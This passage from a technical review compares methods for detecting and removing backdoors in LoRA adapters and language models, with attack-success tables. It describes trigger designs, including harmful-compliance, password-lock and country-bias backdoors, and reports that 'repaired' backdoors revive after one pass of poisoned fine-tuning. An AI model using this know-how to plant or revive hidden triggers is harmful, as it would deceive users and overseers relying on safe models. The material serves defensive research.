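Screening adapters for backdoors can work well, but it partly depends on guessing the trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, added many prefixes to an adapter's inputs and looked for those that changed its answers unusually often. In a set of 34 adapters, this separated the poisoned ones from the clean ones perfectly when some prefixes contained words close to the trigger. Without such prefixes, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms. Adding a screening stage therefore reduces the projection's main advantage,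 which is that it needs no knowledge of the trigger.

A defender can also inspect the weights, as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes for screening large public collections. Lelle found a simple statistic that identified every poisoned adapter for one small model. On a larger model from the same family, the statistic's ranking score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than chance. The behavioural test transferred to the larger model without adjustment.

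Another possible signal of a backdoor is how far an adapter turns the base model's refusal direction, which Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured in *LoRA-Patch*. A clean adapter turned it moderately, and five backdoored ones turned it much more. However, the comparison included only one clean adapter, and the backdoors were especially likely to disturb refusals because they made the model comply with harmful requests. The signal might be weaker for a backdoor that inserts a link or changes a label.

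Some defences don't edit the adapter. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for prompts that cause spikes in the output of A. On one model, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 4.8% for a backdoor that produces negative opinions, and from 85.9% to zero for one that bypasses refusals. Fu and Gao suggest using such checks alongside behavioural tests. They also recommend filtering the model's outputs after a repair, since neither screening nor projection catches everything.

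### Suppressed backdoors return

A backdoor can remain in the weights even when the ASR is zero. Fu and Gao briefly fine-tuned the repaired model on a few poisoned examples. After one pass through them, its ASR was back at 100%, while the clean base model's was still zero after the same training. Something in the repaired adapter had made the backdoor faster to relearn.

The head start was short, because the base model also reached 100% after a second pass. An attacker who can fine-tune a model on poisoned examples can therefore plant a new backdoor almost as easily as revive an old one. The result is mainly useful for measuring what the repair left behind, although it could also matter to a user whose later training data contain a few poisoned examples. Every test used poisoned examples, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on clean data would also revive the backdoor.

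*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) had already reported a similar finding. Repaired models regained their backdoors within a few passes, while models that had never had one kept a low ASR. Models repaired by training on the real triggered examples with correct labels also kept a low ASR, but few defenders have those examples.

Li and Kim's dual-end projection, a method they proposed in 2026, addresses part of the problem. Ordinary projection stops an adapter from producing output along the suspect direction, but leaves A's response to the trigger intact. Li and Kim project both ends of the update:

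ΔW(new) = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of U are suspect output directions and those of V are suspect input directions. Fu and Gao rebuilt the method with one direction at each end. It lowered the ASR to zero, but one pass of further training brought it back to 97.2% in one version and 91.7% in another. On average, one strong direction accounts for less than half of an update's squared size, so a good deal survives. Using more directions might have given Li and Kim's method a better result.

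The backdoors also returned after both kinds of pruning and after versions of NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch. The LoRA-Patch result is weak evidence about the original method, because Fu and Gao turned it into a weight edit. In the original, Huo and colleagues add steering vectors to the activations while the model runs, without changing the adapter, so the backdoor remains in the weights by design. Their own results also show less complete suppression of the backdoors. Across three models, the average ASR fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about one to two points.

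Repeating the dual-end projection with new directions gradually removed the head start. After one round, 58% of the adapter's response to the trigger remained, and the backdoor returned completely in one pass. With 28% remaining, the ASR after one pass was 75%; with 17% it was 8%, and with 12% it was zero. Scrambling a poisoned adapter's directions without changing its size prevented the return, but enlarging the adapter with random noise did not, so its overall size was not the cause.

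Six rounds shortened B by two thirds, leaving about 11% of its squared length. By then the defender has removed most of the adapter along with the backdoor. The model still relearns the attack by the second pass, as the base model does.

### Filling the gap with clean directions

Fu and Gao propose two stronger edits. The first, dual-subspace erasure, removes six directions from each end of the update in one step, which leaves at most two of the original eight. The second adds "benign anchoring". The defender takes an adapter trained on clean data, removes anything that lies along the retained output directions, and uses SVD to find the six strongest parts of what remains. These parts fill the six places that the erasure left empty.

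The idea came from the observation that an adapter trained on clean data resists poisoning for longer than the base model. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated such an adapter's output directions but kept all its strengths the same, the resistance disappeared, so it depends on what the adapter has learned. Subtraction alone can't provide this resistance, because at most it restores the base model.

The next table shows the ASR after one and two passes of further training on poisoned examples, averaged over three runs with 50 test prompts. It also shows the perplexity on ordinary answers before that training.

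| Model | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 24.6 |
| Erasure only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 24.1 |
| Erasure and anchoring, 1,000 clean examples | 1.3% | 43.3% | 6.5 |
| Clean adapter alone, 1,000 examples | 0.0% | 42.0% | 6.1 |
| Erasure and anchoring, 100 clean examples | 5.3% | 81.3% | 6.9 |
| Clean adapter alone, 100 examples | 6.7% | 76.0% | 6.7 |

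Anchoring makes a large difference, but the clean adapter does about as well by itself in every column. Fu and Gao describe the method as training-free, which is true only if the defender already has the clean adapter. Training that adapter took 531 seconds with 1,000 examples and 69 seconds with 100. A defender who has a clean adapter for the right task could use it and discard the suspect one. The combined method would be worthwhile if the two retained directions preserved a skill that the clean adapter lacked, but the experiments don't measure this.

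The protection is also temporary. After a third pass, the ASR was 100% in every case Fu and Gao report. It reached 100% after the second pass, even with anchoring, for a trigger based on sentence style and for one that required two phrases together. On another model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor returned completely after the first pass when erasure was used without anchoring.

Fu and Gao did not repeat the tests of concise replies or headings with these stronger edits. Removing six of eight directions from a harmless adapter would presumably do more damage than removing one, and the anchor would replace the lost skills with the reference adapter's.

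### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

A suppressed backdoor may also respond to inputs the defender never tested. In image classifiers whose repairs had made the original trigger almost useless, Abad and colleagues found other patterns that still produced the attacker's answer. After Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the original triggers worked 8% to 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the new patterns worked 63% to 85% of the time. After BAN, a repair that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time and the new patterns 74% to 87%. Teaching the model to ignore one new pattern usually left others that worked.

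These patterns are less convenient for an attacker than an ordinary trigger, since each suits only a particular picture and model. It is also hard to tell how many of them use the backdoor. Slight, deliberate changes to a picture can often make a classifier with no backdoor give a chosen answer, and Abad and colleagues do not report how often their search succeeds on clean models. They argue that their patterns use the backdoor because the patterns move the activations along its direction. But a trigger's direction can nearly coincide with that of the target class, so a pattern that only made the picture resemble the target class might pass the same test.

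The question remains open for LoRA adapters. Fu and Gao tried 20 endings on the repaired Qwen2.5-0.5B model, and none activated the backdoor, including those not used to find the projection direction. They did not search for others that might.

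## How separable backdoors are from ordinary features

Prototype-based unlearning assumes that different backdoors have something in common, since otherwise an average of known backdoors would not help against a new one. It also assumes that the model can perform its ordinary tasks without that common part. Iwahana and colleagues explain that most removal methods look for neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, on the assumption that these neurons matter less for normal predictions.

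Backdoor vectors resemble one another far more than expected by chance, but this doesn't show that they are separable from ordinary features, because ordinary answers may depend on whatever the vectors share. In the InstantForget tests, for example, all four triggers used the same aeroplane direction as real aeroplanes. Conversely, a neuron used only by one backdoor would be safe to delete, but a prototype built from other backdoors wouldn't help a defender find it.

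### A few neurons in one model

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can lose a backdoor and keep most of its abilities. The method attaches a switch to every neuron, which here means any single output of a weight matrix, and uses gradient training to decide which neurons to turn off. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so each switch is set by an adjustable number z. The neuron is on if sigmoid(z), which converts z to a value between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. To compute the gradient for z, the method treats the switch as if its value were sigmoid(z).

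The method trains two sets of switches at once. The first defines a clean model, which must answer ordinary prompts as before and triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. The second defines a "backdoor circuit", which must produce the attacker's output on triggered prompts and fail on ordinary ones. Further penalties keep the clean model large and the circuit small, and discourage overlap between them. Training takes about half an hour with 100 examples, but the defender must know the trigger.

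Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A made-up Latin phrase caused refusals, the string "cf" made the model comply with harmful requests, and a poetic style made it mislabel news articles. The table shows the effect of switching off the neurons missing from the clean model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR | ASR on a different dataset | MMLU | GSM8K |
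|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 68.8 → 67.2 | 72.5 → 72.0 |
| Llama, compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4 → 67.9 | 72.6 → 70.9 |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 69.7 → 66.4 | 73.8 → 73.3 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5 → 75.7 | 80.3 → 86.3 |
| Qwen, compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1 → 74.6 | 86.1 → 82.8 |
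| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 77.2 → 76.3 | 88.9 → 86.5 |

Unlearning almost eliminates the refusal backdoor in Llama, with very little damage to ordinary behaviour. The repaired model also answers triggered prompts again, and the overlap between its answers and the reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, about the same as for the original model. The other cases are less clean. MMLU scores fell in five of the six tests, by up to 3.3 points, and the poetic trigger still worked on 30.1% of articles from a second news source. On untriggered prompts from the dataset used to plant the compliance backdoor in Qwen, overlap with the reference answers fell from 92.9% to 82.5%, a bigger change than on either general test.

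Yu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the backdoor circuit is "orthogonal" to normal abilities. In Llama, about 1.7% of the neurons form a circuit that can produce the refusals by itself. The neurons shared by this circuit and the repaired model also make up 1.70% of the total, so nearly the whole circuit remains after the repair. The overlap is a small share of the model only because the circuit is small, and a random 1.7% of neurons would overlap just as much.

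The repair seems to disable a few essential parts of the backdoor and leave most of it in place. Ordinary answers may not need all the parts that remain, since the training rewards the clean model for keeping neurons. The experiment shows that each model could do without the neurons it lost. It doesn't test whether different backdoors depend on the same neurons, because Yu and colleagues fitted the switches separately to each backdoor.

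### Features that recur across backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested for a shared component directly. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that OrthoEraser uses to break activations down into features. An SAE has many more features than the layer has dimensions, and it approximates an activation vector h as

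h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how active that feature is. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. The SAE favours the second description because it needs only one active feature.

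For each of three backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten SAE features whose average activity differed most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one locked the model so that it answered normally only after a password. Five of the roughly 65,000 features were on at least two of the three lists.

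They then tested each feature by suppressing and amplifying it. Both tests change the activations to

h′ = h + αdᵢ.

A negative α suppresses the feature. If this stops the attack on triggered prompts, the backdoor depends on the feature. A positive α amplifies the feature. If clean prompts then produce the target behaviour, the feature can cause it without the trigger. The first number in each cell below is the percentage reduction in ASR from suppression, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the target behaviour after amplification. Mahmoud and colleagues did not use the last four backdoors to choose the features.

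| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| "Watching" message | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
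| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, BadEdit | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

The results are good evidence that backdoors with different triggers and outputs share features. In the most striking case, suppressing F33881 nearly eliminated a sentiment backdoor that had not been used to select that feature. But no single feature works against every backdoor. Suppressing F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. A defender without triggered prompts would not know which feature to suppress.

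The amplification results are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues also amplified a general direction for misaligned behaviour, and both sentiment models then gave the attacker's label on every clean prompt. But suppressing that direction lowered ASR by less than 4%. It may therefore be fairly easy to push a classifier into a particular wrong answer, even along a direction that the backdoor doesn't need.

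Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how suppressing the five features affects answers to clean prompts, so their experiment shows that backdoors share these features but not that the model can answer ordinary prompts without them. Their only test of general ability used another method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which blocks the shared directions during training. On Qwen3-8B, CAFT lowered the attack success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3%.

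For one Llama and two Gemma models, average MMLU scores were slightly higher with CAFT than after ordinary poisoned fine-tuning. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without CAFT, as guessing would. Something probably went wrong in testing these two models, since the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 77% in the SafeSeek tests. Mahmoud and colleagues give no MMLU results for Qwen3-8B, the model in which they found and suppressed the five features.

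There are two reasons to think that ordinary answers also use these features. The SAEs were public ones made for the standard models, so their features presumably describe activity that existed before anyone planted a backdoor. The features also don't separate triggered prompts from clean ones very sharply. On Qwen3-8B, the best single feature for each backdoor gave a triggered prompt a more suspicious value than a clean one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

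The password lock's trigger restores normal answers, and amplifying four of the five features had the same effect. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features control a switch between modes of behaviour, including whether the model complies with a request. A chat model needs such a switch to refuse some requests and comply with others.

Some backdoors don't use the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions with a 2027 date. The five shared features had little effect on this bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specialised for Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. A prototype built from other backdoors would miss these two features, and deleting them would probably damage the model's ordinary knowledge of Hebrew and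 Israel.

### Ordinary features inside a backdoor

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tool to show how much a backdoor relies on features that are already active in normal use. It compares two ways of poisoning a classifier. Dirty-label attacks, like BadNets, change the labels of the examples that contain the trigger, while clean-label attacks, like SIG, do not.

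They measured activity in four conditions, pairing a clean or poisoned model with a clean or triggered input. In one dirty-label attack, the trigger raised the clean model's score for the target label, relative to the correct one, by 0.5. The poisoned weights alone changed it by almost nothing. Together they raised it by 18.7, so about 18.2 of the increase came from the combination. Zeng and colleagues then took the features that contributed most to such increases and sorted them into four groups:

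| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

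The four middle columns give the activity of one example of each type, and the last two give the type's share across three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. Interaction features are well suited to removal because they are nearly inactive unless a poisoned model receives an input containing its trigger. They were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, while mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings.

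Deleting the mixed feature in the table would remove the activity of 52.9 caused by the trigger, but also the activity of 28.7 on ordinary inputs. The backdoor also works partly by silencing the suppressed feature, so the defender has to restore that feature's activity, which projection cannot do.

Zeng and colleagues therefore "clamp" suspicious features, replacing their activity with the values from a reference model. This would lower the mixed feature's activity from 52.9 to about 26 and raise the suppressed feature's from zero to about 15. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, no ASR exceeded 15.4% and clean accuracy never fell by more than half a point. With only the public base model as the reference, the highest remaining ASR was 28.2% and the largest loss of accuracy was 3.4 points.

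These results suggest that a defender can separate the backdoor's effect on a feature from the feature's ordinary activity, even when the two share a direction. The base-model results are more useful because defenders rarely have a clean fine-tuned model. However, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender would need triggered inputs to identify that point.

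The mix of features may explain why defences succeed against one kind of attack and fail against the other. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR lowered the average ASR to 17.3% for dirty-label attacks but left it around 90% for clean-label ones. RepGuard, which tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, had the opposite result, with 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. However, the comparison tables for all three models list identical ASRs before any defence, so at least two of the tables must contain copied values.

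The exact shares in the table are also unreliable because they depend on how Zeng and colleagues define an active feature. When they varied the two thresholds in the definition, the share of interaction features in Llama's dirty-label attacks ranged from 37% to 99%. The two kinds of attack differed in the same direction at every setting they tried, so that direction is much better established than the size of the difference.

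### Pruning two kinds of backdoor

A cruder test is to delete large parts of a model and see whether the backdoor or the general ability fails first. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with models from a collection of about 800 that they had backdoored. They expected backdoors to fail first, because fine-tuning adds them using a narrow set of examples, while pretraining spreads general skills across many parts of the network.

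One group of backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. The model kept roughly three quarters of its original MMLU score. Removing half of the individual weights throughout the model lowered the ASR to about 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 30%, close to guessing.

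Another group of backdoors made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. Removing half of the attention heads or MLP layers lowered their attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this type of backdoor is at least as widely distributed across the model as general capability. Removing 90% of the model reduced MMLU accuracy to chance but raised the ASR to between 61% and 81%.

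The difference between the groups is smaller than this suggests. The fall in MMLU accuracy from 58% to 44% is a loss of about 42% of the score above chance, while the sentiment backdoor lost about 43% of its attack success rate. The refusal-suppressing backdoors lost between about half and two thirds of theirs, with a similar loss of ability, so they were more fragile but hardly separable from ordinary features.

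The two measures of success may also be biased in opposite directions. A harmful answer counts only if the model carries out the request, which a badly damaged model may be unable to do. A negative tone requires much less skill, and another language model judges it. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the pruned models sounded negative without the trigger, so the high ASR after 90% pruning may reflect text that is garbled or gloomy with or without it.

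### Why the results differ

Yu and colleagues used SafeSeek, which searches with the trigger, to find and remove less than half a percent of the neurons. Hughes and colleagues removed half of a model's heads or layers with pruning methods that did not use the trigger. A backdoor can therefore have a few critical neurons that a search using the trigger finds and pruning without it mostly misses.

Even within SafeSeek, the result depends on which components are removed. When Yu and colleagues repeated the refusal test in Llama with whole attention heads, they had to remove 3.6% of them, and the trigger still worked 6.6% of the time. Removing a mixture of heads and neurons lowered that rate to 0.8%, but the GSM8K score fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

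How separable a backdoor is also depends on the layer and the type of SAE. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the 8B model continue an English text in French. At layer 15, the best SAE feature identified the trigger perfectly, and removing the candidate features lowered the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points. At layer 26, the best feature was still a fairly good detector, but removing the candidate features lowered the share by only 6 points.

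Antoun and colleagues found another perfect detector with a different type of SAE at layer 15, but removing the candidates again had an effect of only 6 points. They also found that features in the attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger without controlling the switch to French. The features that controlled the switch were in the residual stream, the running representation to which every layer adds its output. A method that selects whatever responds most to a trigger may therefore remove something that has little effect on the attack.

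The same French trigger can appear either separate from ordinary features or entangled with them, depending on which part of the model researchers examine. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranks Gaperon's attention heads by their importance for the triggers and, separately, for ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The paper warns that simply removing such heads could damage general abilities.

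*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger's signal travels through an 8B model in a subspace that the model's ordinary language-identity calculations do not interfere with. The final MLP layer then turns the signal into French words. Perhaps an edit to the middle layers could stop the trigger without damaging ordinary French, while an edit near the output could not.

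How well a backdoor can be suppressed also depends on how the attacker plants it and what output it is meant to produce. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, suppressing F33881 worked much better against the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor than against the one planted with BadEdit. A backdoor that causes refusals overlaps with refusals the model needs, and CAFT was less effective against it than against most of the others.

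Finally, a general test may not show that a repair has destroyed a specific ability. Yu and colleagues also used SafeSeek to find the parts of a normal Llama model that help it refuse harmful requests. Removing 3.0% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the MLP neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 69.7% to 64.2%, and its GSM8K score from 70.5% to 67.6%. By the standard often applied to backdoor removal, the model had kept most of its usefulness, even though it had lost nearly all its refusals.

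## Removal fitted to the individual model

How much a backdoor overlaps with ordinary features varies between models and attacks, so a prototype made in advance may fit a particular model badly. Other methods train the suspect model a little further and use the resulting changes to decide what to remove. Unlike ProtoPurify, they don't need a clean base model, but the defender usually has to know the trigger, reconstruct it, or plant a second backdoor and hope it behaves like the attacker's.

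### Strengthening a backdoor in order to subtract it

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) introduces TBAR, a method that trains a model further on its own backdoor and then reverses the change. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small set of pictures that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, computes the task vector τ of this extra training, and subtracts ατ from the backdoored model's weights. The defender chooses the strength α by trying several values on a separate set of pictures.

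Suppose one coordinate of the weights carries the task and another carries the backdoor, and the suspect model is at (4, 3). Training on triggered pictures moves it to (4.1, 4), so τ = (0.1, 1). With α = 3, subtracting ατ from the suspect model's weights puts the repaired model at (3.7, 0). This removes the backdoor but also lowers the task coordinate by 0.3, because the extra training changed that coordinate slightly. In practice, mixing clean pictures into the training set made the trade-off worse, presumably because it put more task knowledge into τ.

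Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They first fine-tuned only its image encoder on three classification datasets with three attacks. With 2,000 triggered pictures, TBAR lowered the ASR from above 91% to 2% or less in all nine cases, and clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

The repair is reported to keep 96% of clean accuracy on average, but CLIP had much of that accuracy before any fine-tuning. In the BadNets test on ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and the repair lowered it to 63.9%, losing 3.3 of the 7.6 percentage points gained.

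A vector from a different model can reduce accuracy far more than the model's own vector. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, removing the Blended backdoor with the model's own vector lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A vector from an ImageNet model with the same trigger but a different target lowered it by 11.9 points and left an attack success rate of 5.1%. But for the WaNet backdoor, the vector from a different model lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

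Abdelraheem and colleagues offer "weight disentanglement" as the explanation. Let τ_c be the weight change for the clean task and τ_t the change for the trigger. If the two are disentangled, a model with both changes responds to clean images as if it had only τ_c, and to triggered images as if it had only τ_t. They measured low disagreement between the combined model and the single-change models over a wide range of strengths for the two changes.

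The clean half of this test adds little, because τ_c is defined as what remains of the fine-tuning update after subtracting the trigger vector. At full strength, this half only compares the repaired model with the backdoored one on clean pictures. The other half is more informative, since it implies that the trigger vector alone can give the pre-trained model the backdoor.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

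When the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses the tool DECREE to search for a small pattern that makes the model represent every picture in nearly the same way. The defender adds this pattern to clean pictures, sees which class the model predicts, and fine-tunes on the result in place of real triggered pictures. The real trigger may still work after the reconstructed one stops working, so the defender raises α for about ten more steps, unless clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

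The next table shows ASR followed by clean accuracy on ImageNet for a CLIP model whose image and text encoders both learned the backdoor from captioned pictures. CleanCLIP, a repair method, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean picture-caption pairs. TBAR used 1,500 triggered pairs.

| Attack | Before repair | CleanCLIP | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.5% / 61.7% | 4.1% / 51.4% | 0.4% / 59.3% | 0.3% / 60.3% |
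| Blended | 99.7% / 61.4% | 0.1% / 51.0% | 0.1% / 60.5% | 0.9% / 55.6% |
| WaNet | 93.1% / 61.3% | 0.0% / 51.1% | 0.1% / 60.1% | 0.6% / 56.9% |
| SIG | 99.0% / 61.4% | 5.5% / 51.1% | 0.4% / 59.0% | 5.4% / 55.4% |

TBAR does much less damage than CleanCLIP, including on pictures unrelated to the repair. After the BadNets repair, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 63.9% with TBAR and 48.4% with CleanCLIP. TBAR does more damage when the trigger is unknown. The lower limit in these tests was 90% of the original accuracy, or about 55.3%, and the Blended and SIG results are only just above it.

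The reconstruction can also fail. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, an attack with a patch designed for CLIP, so TBAR can remove that backdoor only if the defender has the real trigger. On a larger CLIP model, unlearning with the reconstructed BadNets trigger left an ASR of 15.3%. For SIG, the reconstructed pattern made both the backdoored model and a clean CLIP model output "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", by comparing the two models' scores, which a defender without a clean model couldn't do.

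The TBAR results do not include accuracy on the target class. If the model lost that class completely, its overall ImageNet accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. Such a loss is plausible because TBAR trains the model to answer "banana" and then pushes it away from that answer. The drop in accuracy also varies with the type of network. In a convolutional version of CLIP, removing the BadNets backdoor lowered accuracy on SUN397 from 77.0% to 67.5%.

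### Finding the parts that new backdoors change

BD-VAX, one of the methods in the NEEDLE comparison, needs neither the real trigger nor a reconstruction of it. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant several backdoors in copies of the suspect language model and reset the parts that change most.

They first studied which parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat a backdoor depends on. Undoing the changes that poisoning had made to the attention blocks did not remove the backdoor. Undoing the changes to the MLP blocks did, but only when they covered at least 12 consecutive blocks. Shuffling the changes between blocks did not stop the attack. The backdoor seems to have many redundant copies, so editing a few layers may not remove it.

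For each simulated backdoor, the defender takes 500 clean instructions, a new trigger and a new harmful answer, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!". As in ProtoPurify, they fine-tune a poisoned copy and a clean copy and subtract one from the other to get a backdoor vector, Δᵢ. After six such pairs, each channel (an internal unit of an MLP block) gets the score

s = average length of Δᵢ + λ × average agreement between the Δᵢ.

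Both averages use only that channel's weights. "Agreement" is the cosine similarity between two backdoors' changes, with negative values counted as zero, and λ is 0.01. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels to random values, or sets them to zero in a LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples then repairs some of the damage.

Both copies in a pair start from the suspect model, so the subtraction cancels anything already in that model, including the attacker's backdoor. The scores therefore contain no direct information about that backdoor. BD-VAX works only if the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels as the simulated backdoors. ProtoPurify makes much the same assumption.

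The agreement term was meant to find changes that recur across backdoors, but it contributes little. In one test, scoring channels by length alone lowered the ASR from 100% to 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score and 77.0% for agreement alone. But adding agreement to length raised the average score on ten ability tests from 58.9 to 59.4, so it may spare a few useful channels.

The table gives ASRs averaged over five attacks, calculated from the individual results.

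| Model and attacker's output | Before repair | Whole model repaired | Adapter repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 87.7% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The averages for insults start low because two of the five attacks barely worked in the first place.

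"Without prior knowledge" in the title is too strong. A set of channels found with insult backdoors worked against insults with other triggers, lowering one ASR from 60.0% to 5.0%. The same channels lowered the ASR of a refusal backdoor only from 98.8% to 84.3%, while channels found with refusals lowered it to 7.5%. The defender therefore has to guess what kind of output the attacker wants. On Mistral-7B, the defender also has to reset some attention heads. The ASR was 53.3% after resetting two heads and 8.1% after resetting eight, but a defender without the trigger could not measure this difference. This sensitivity may help explain BD-VAX's weaker results in the NEEDLE comparison.

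Li and Kim measured ordinary abilities mainly after removing one insult backdoor. In the 7B model, the average over eight reasoning and reading tests was 66.3 for the clean model, 62.8 after the attack and 64.6 after the repair. A fairer baseline for the repair is the same fine-tuning without resetting channels, which scored 65.0. On MMLU, the repair scored 44.0 and fine-tuning alone scored 44.9, so resetting the channels seems to lower scores by about half a point to a point.

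For adapters, the defender sets 35% to 40% of the MLP channels to zero. The repaired models did well on the general tests, but these are weak evidence that an adapter has kept a specialised skill somebody might have downloaded it for. The general tests also do not cover refusals of harmful requests, which became less frequent after BD-VAX in the NEEDLE tests.

### Planting a backdoor and removing it again

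BD-VAX discards its poisoned copies once it has the scores. Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, instead plants backdoors in the model it will repair and then trains the model to ignore them. Lin and colleagues expect the attacker's backdoor to disappear along with the planted ones.

In their example, the trigger "Current year 2024" makes a film-review classifier put "Aha" before its answer. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean reviews and on reviews with either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both should produce the answer "What can I say". An extra penalty draws the two triggers together. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average final-layer activations for the two triggers, each triggered input with activations h adds

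‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²

to the penalty, which training averages over the inputs for each trigger. After this stage, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", even though the defender never used it. The defender then fine-tunes on the planted triggers with the correct answers, and the attacker's trigger should now give correct answers too.

Lin and colleagues show that the three triggers' activations lie close together in the final layer. This is weak evidence that the backdoors were similar to begin with, because the final layer comes just before the answer and all three triggers now produce the same answer. An experiment with attention heads is more convincing. Before the planting, the attacker's backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, as the planted backdoors did, and disrupting a single head there lowered its ASR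 by about 94%.

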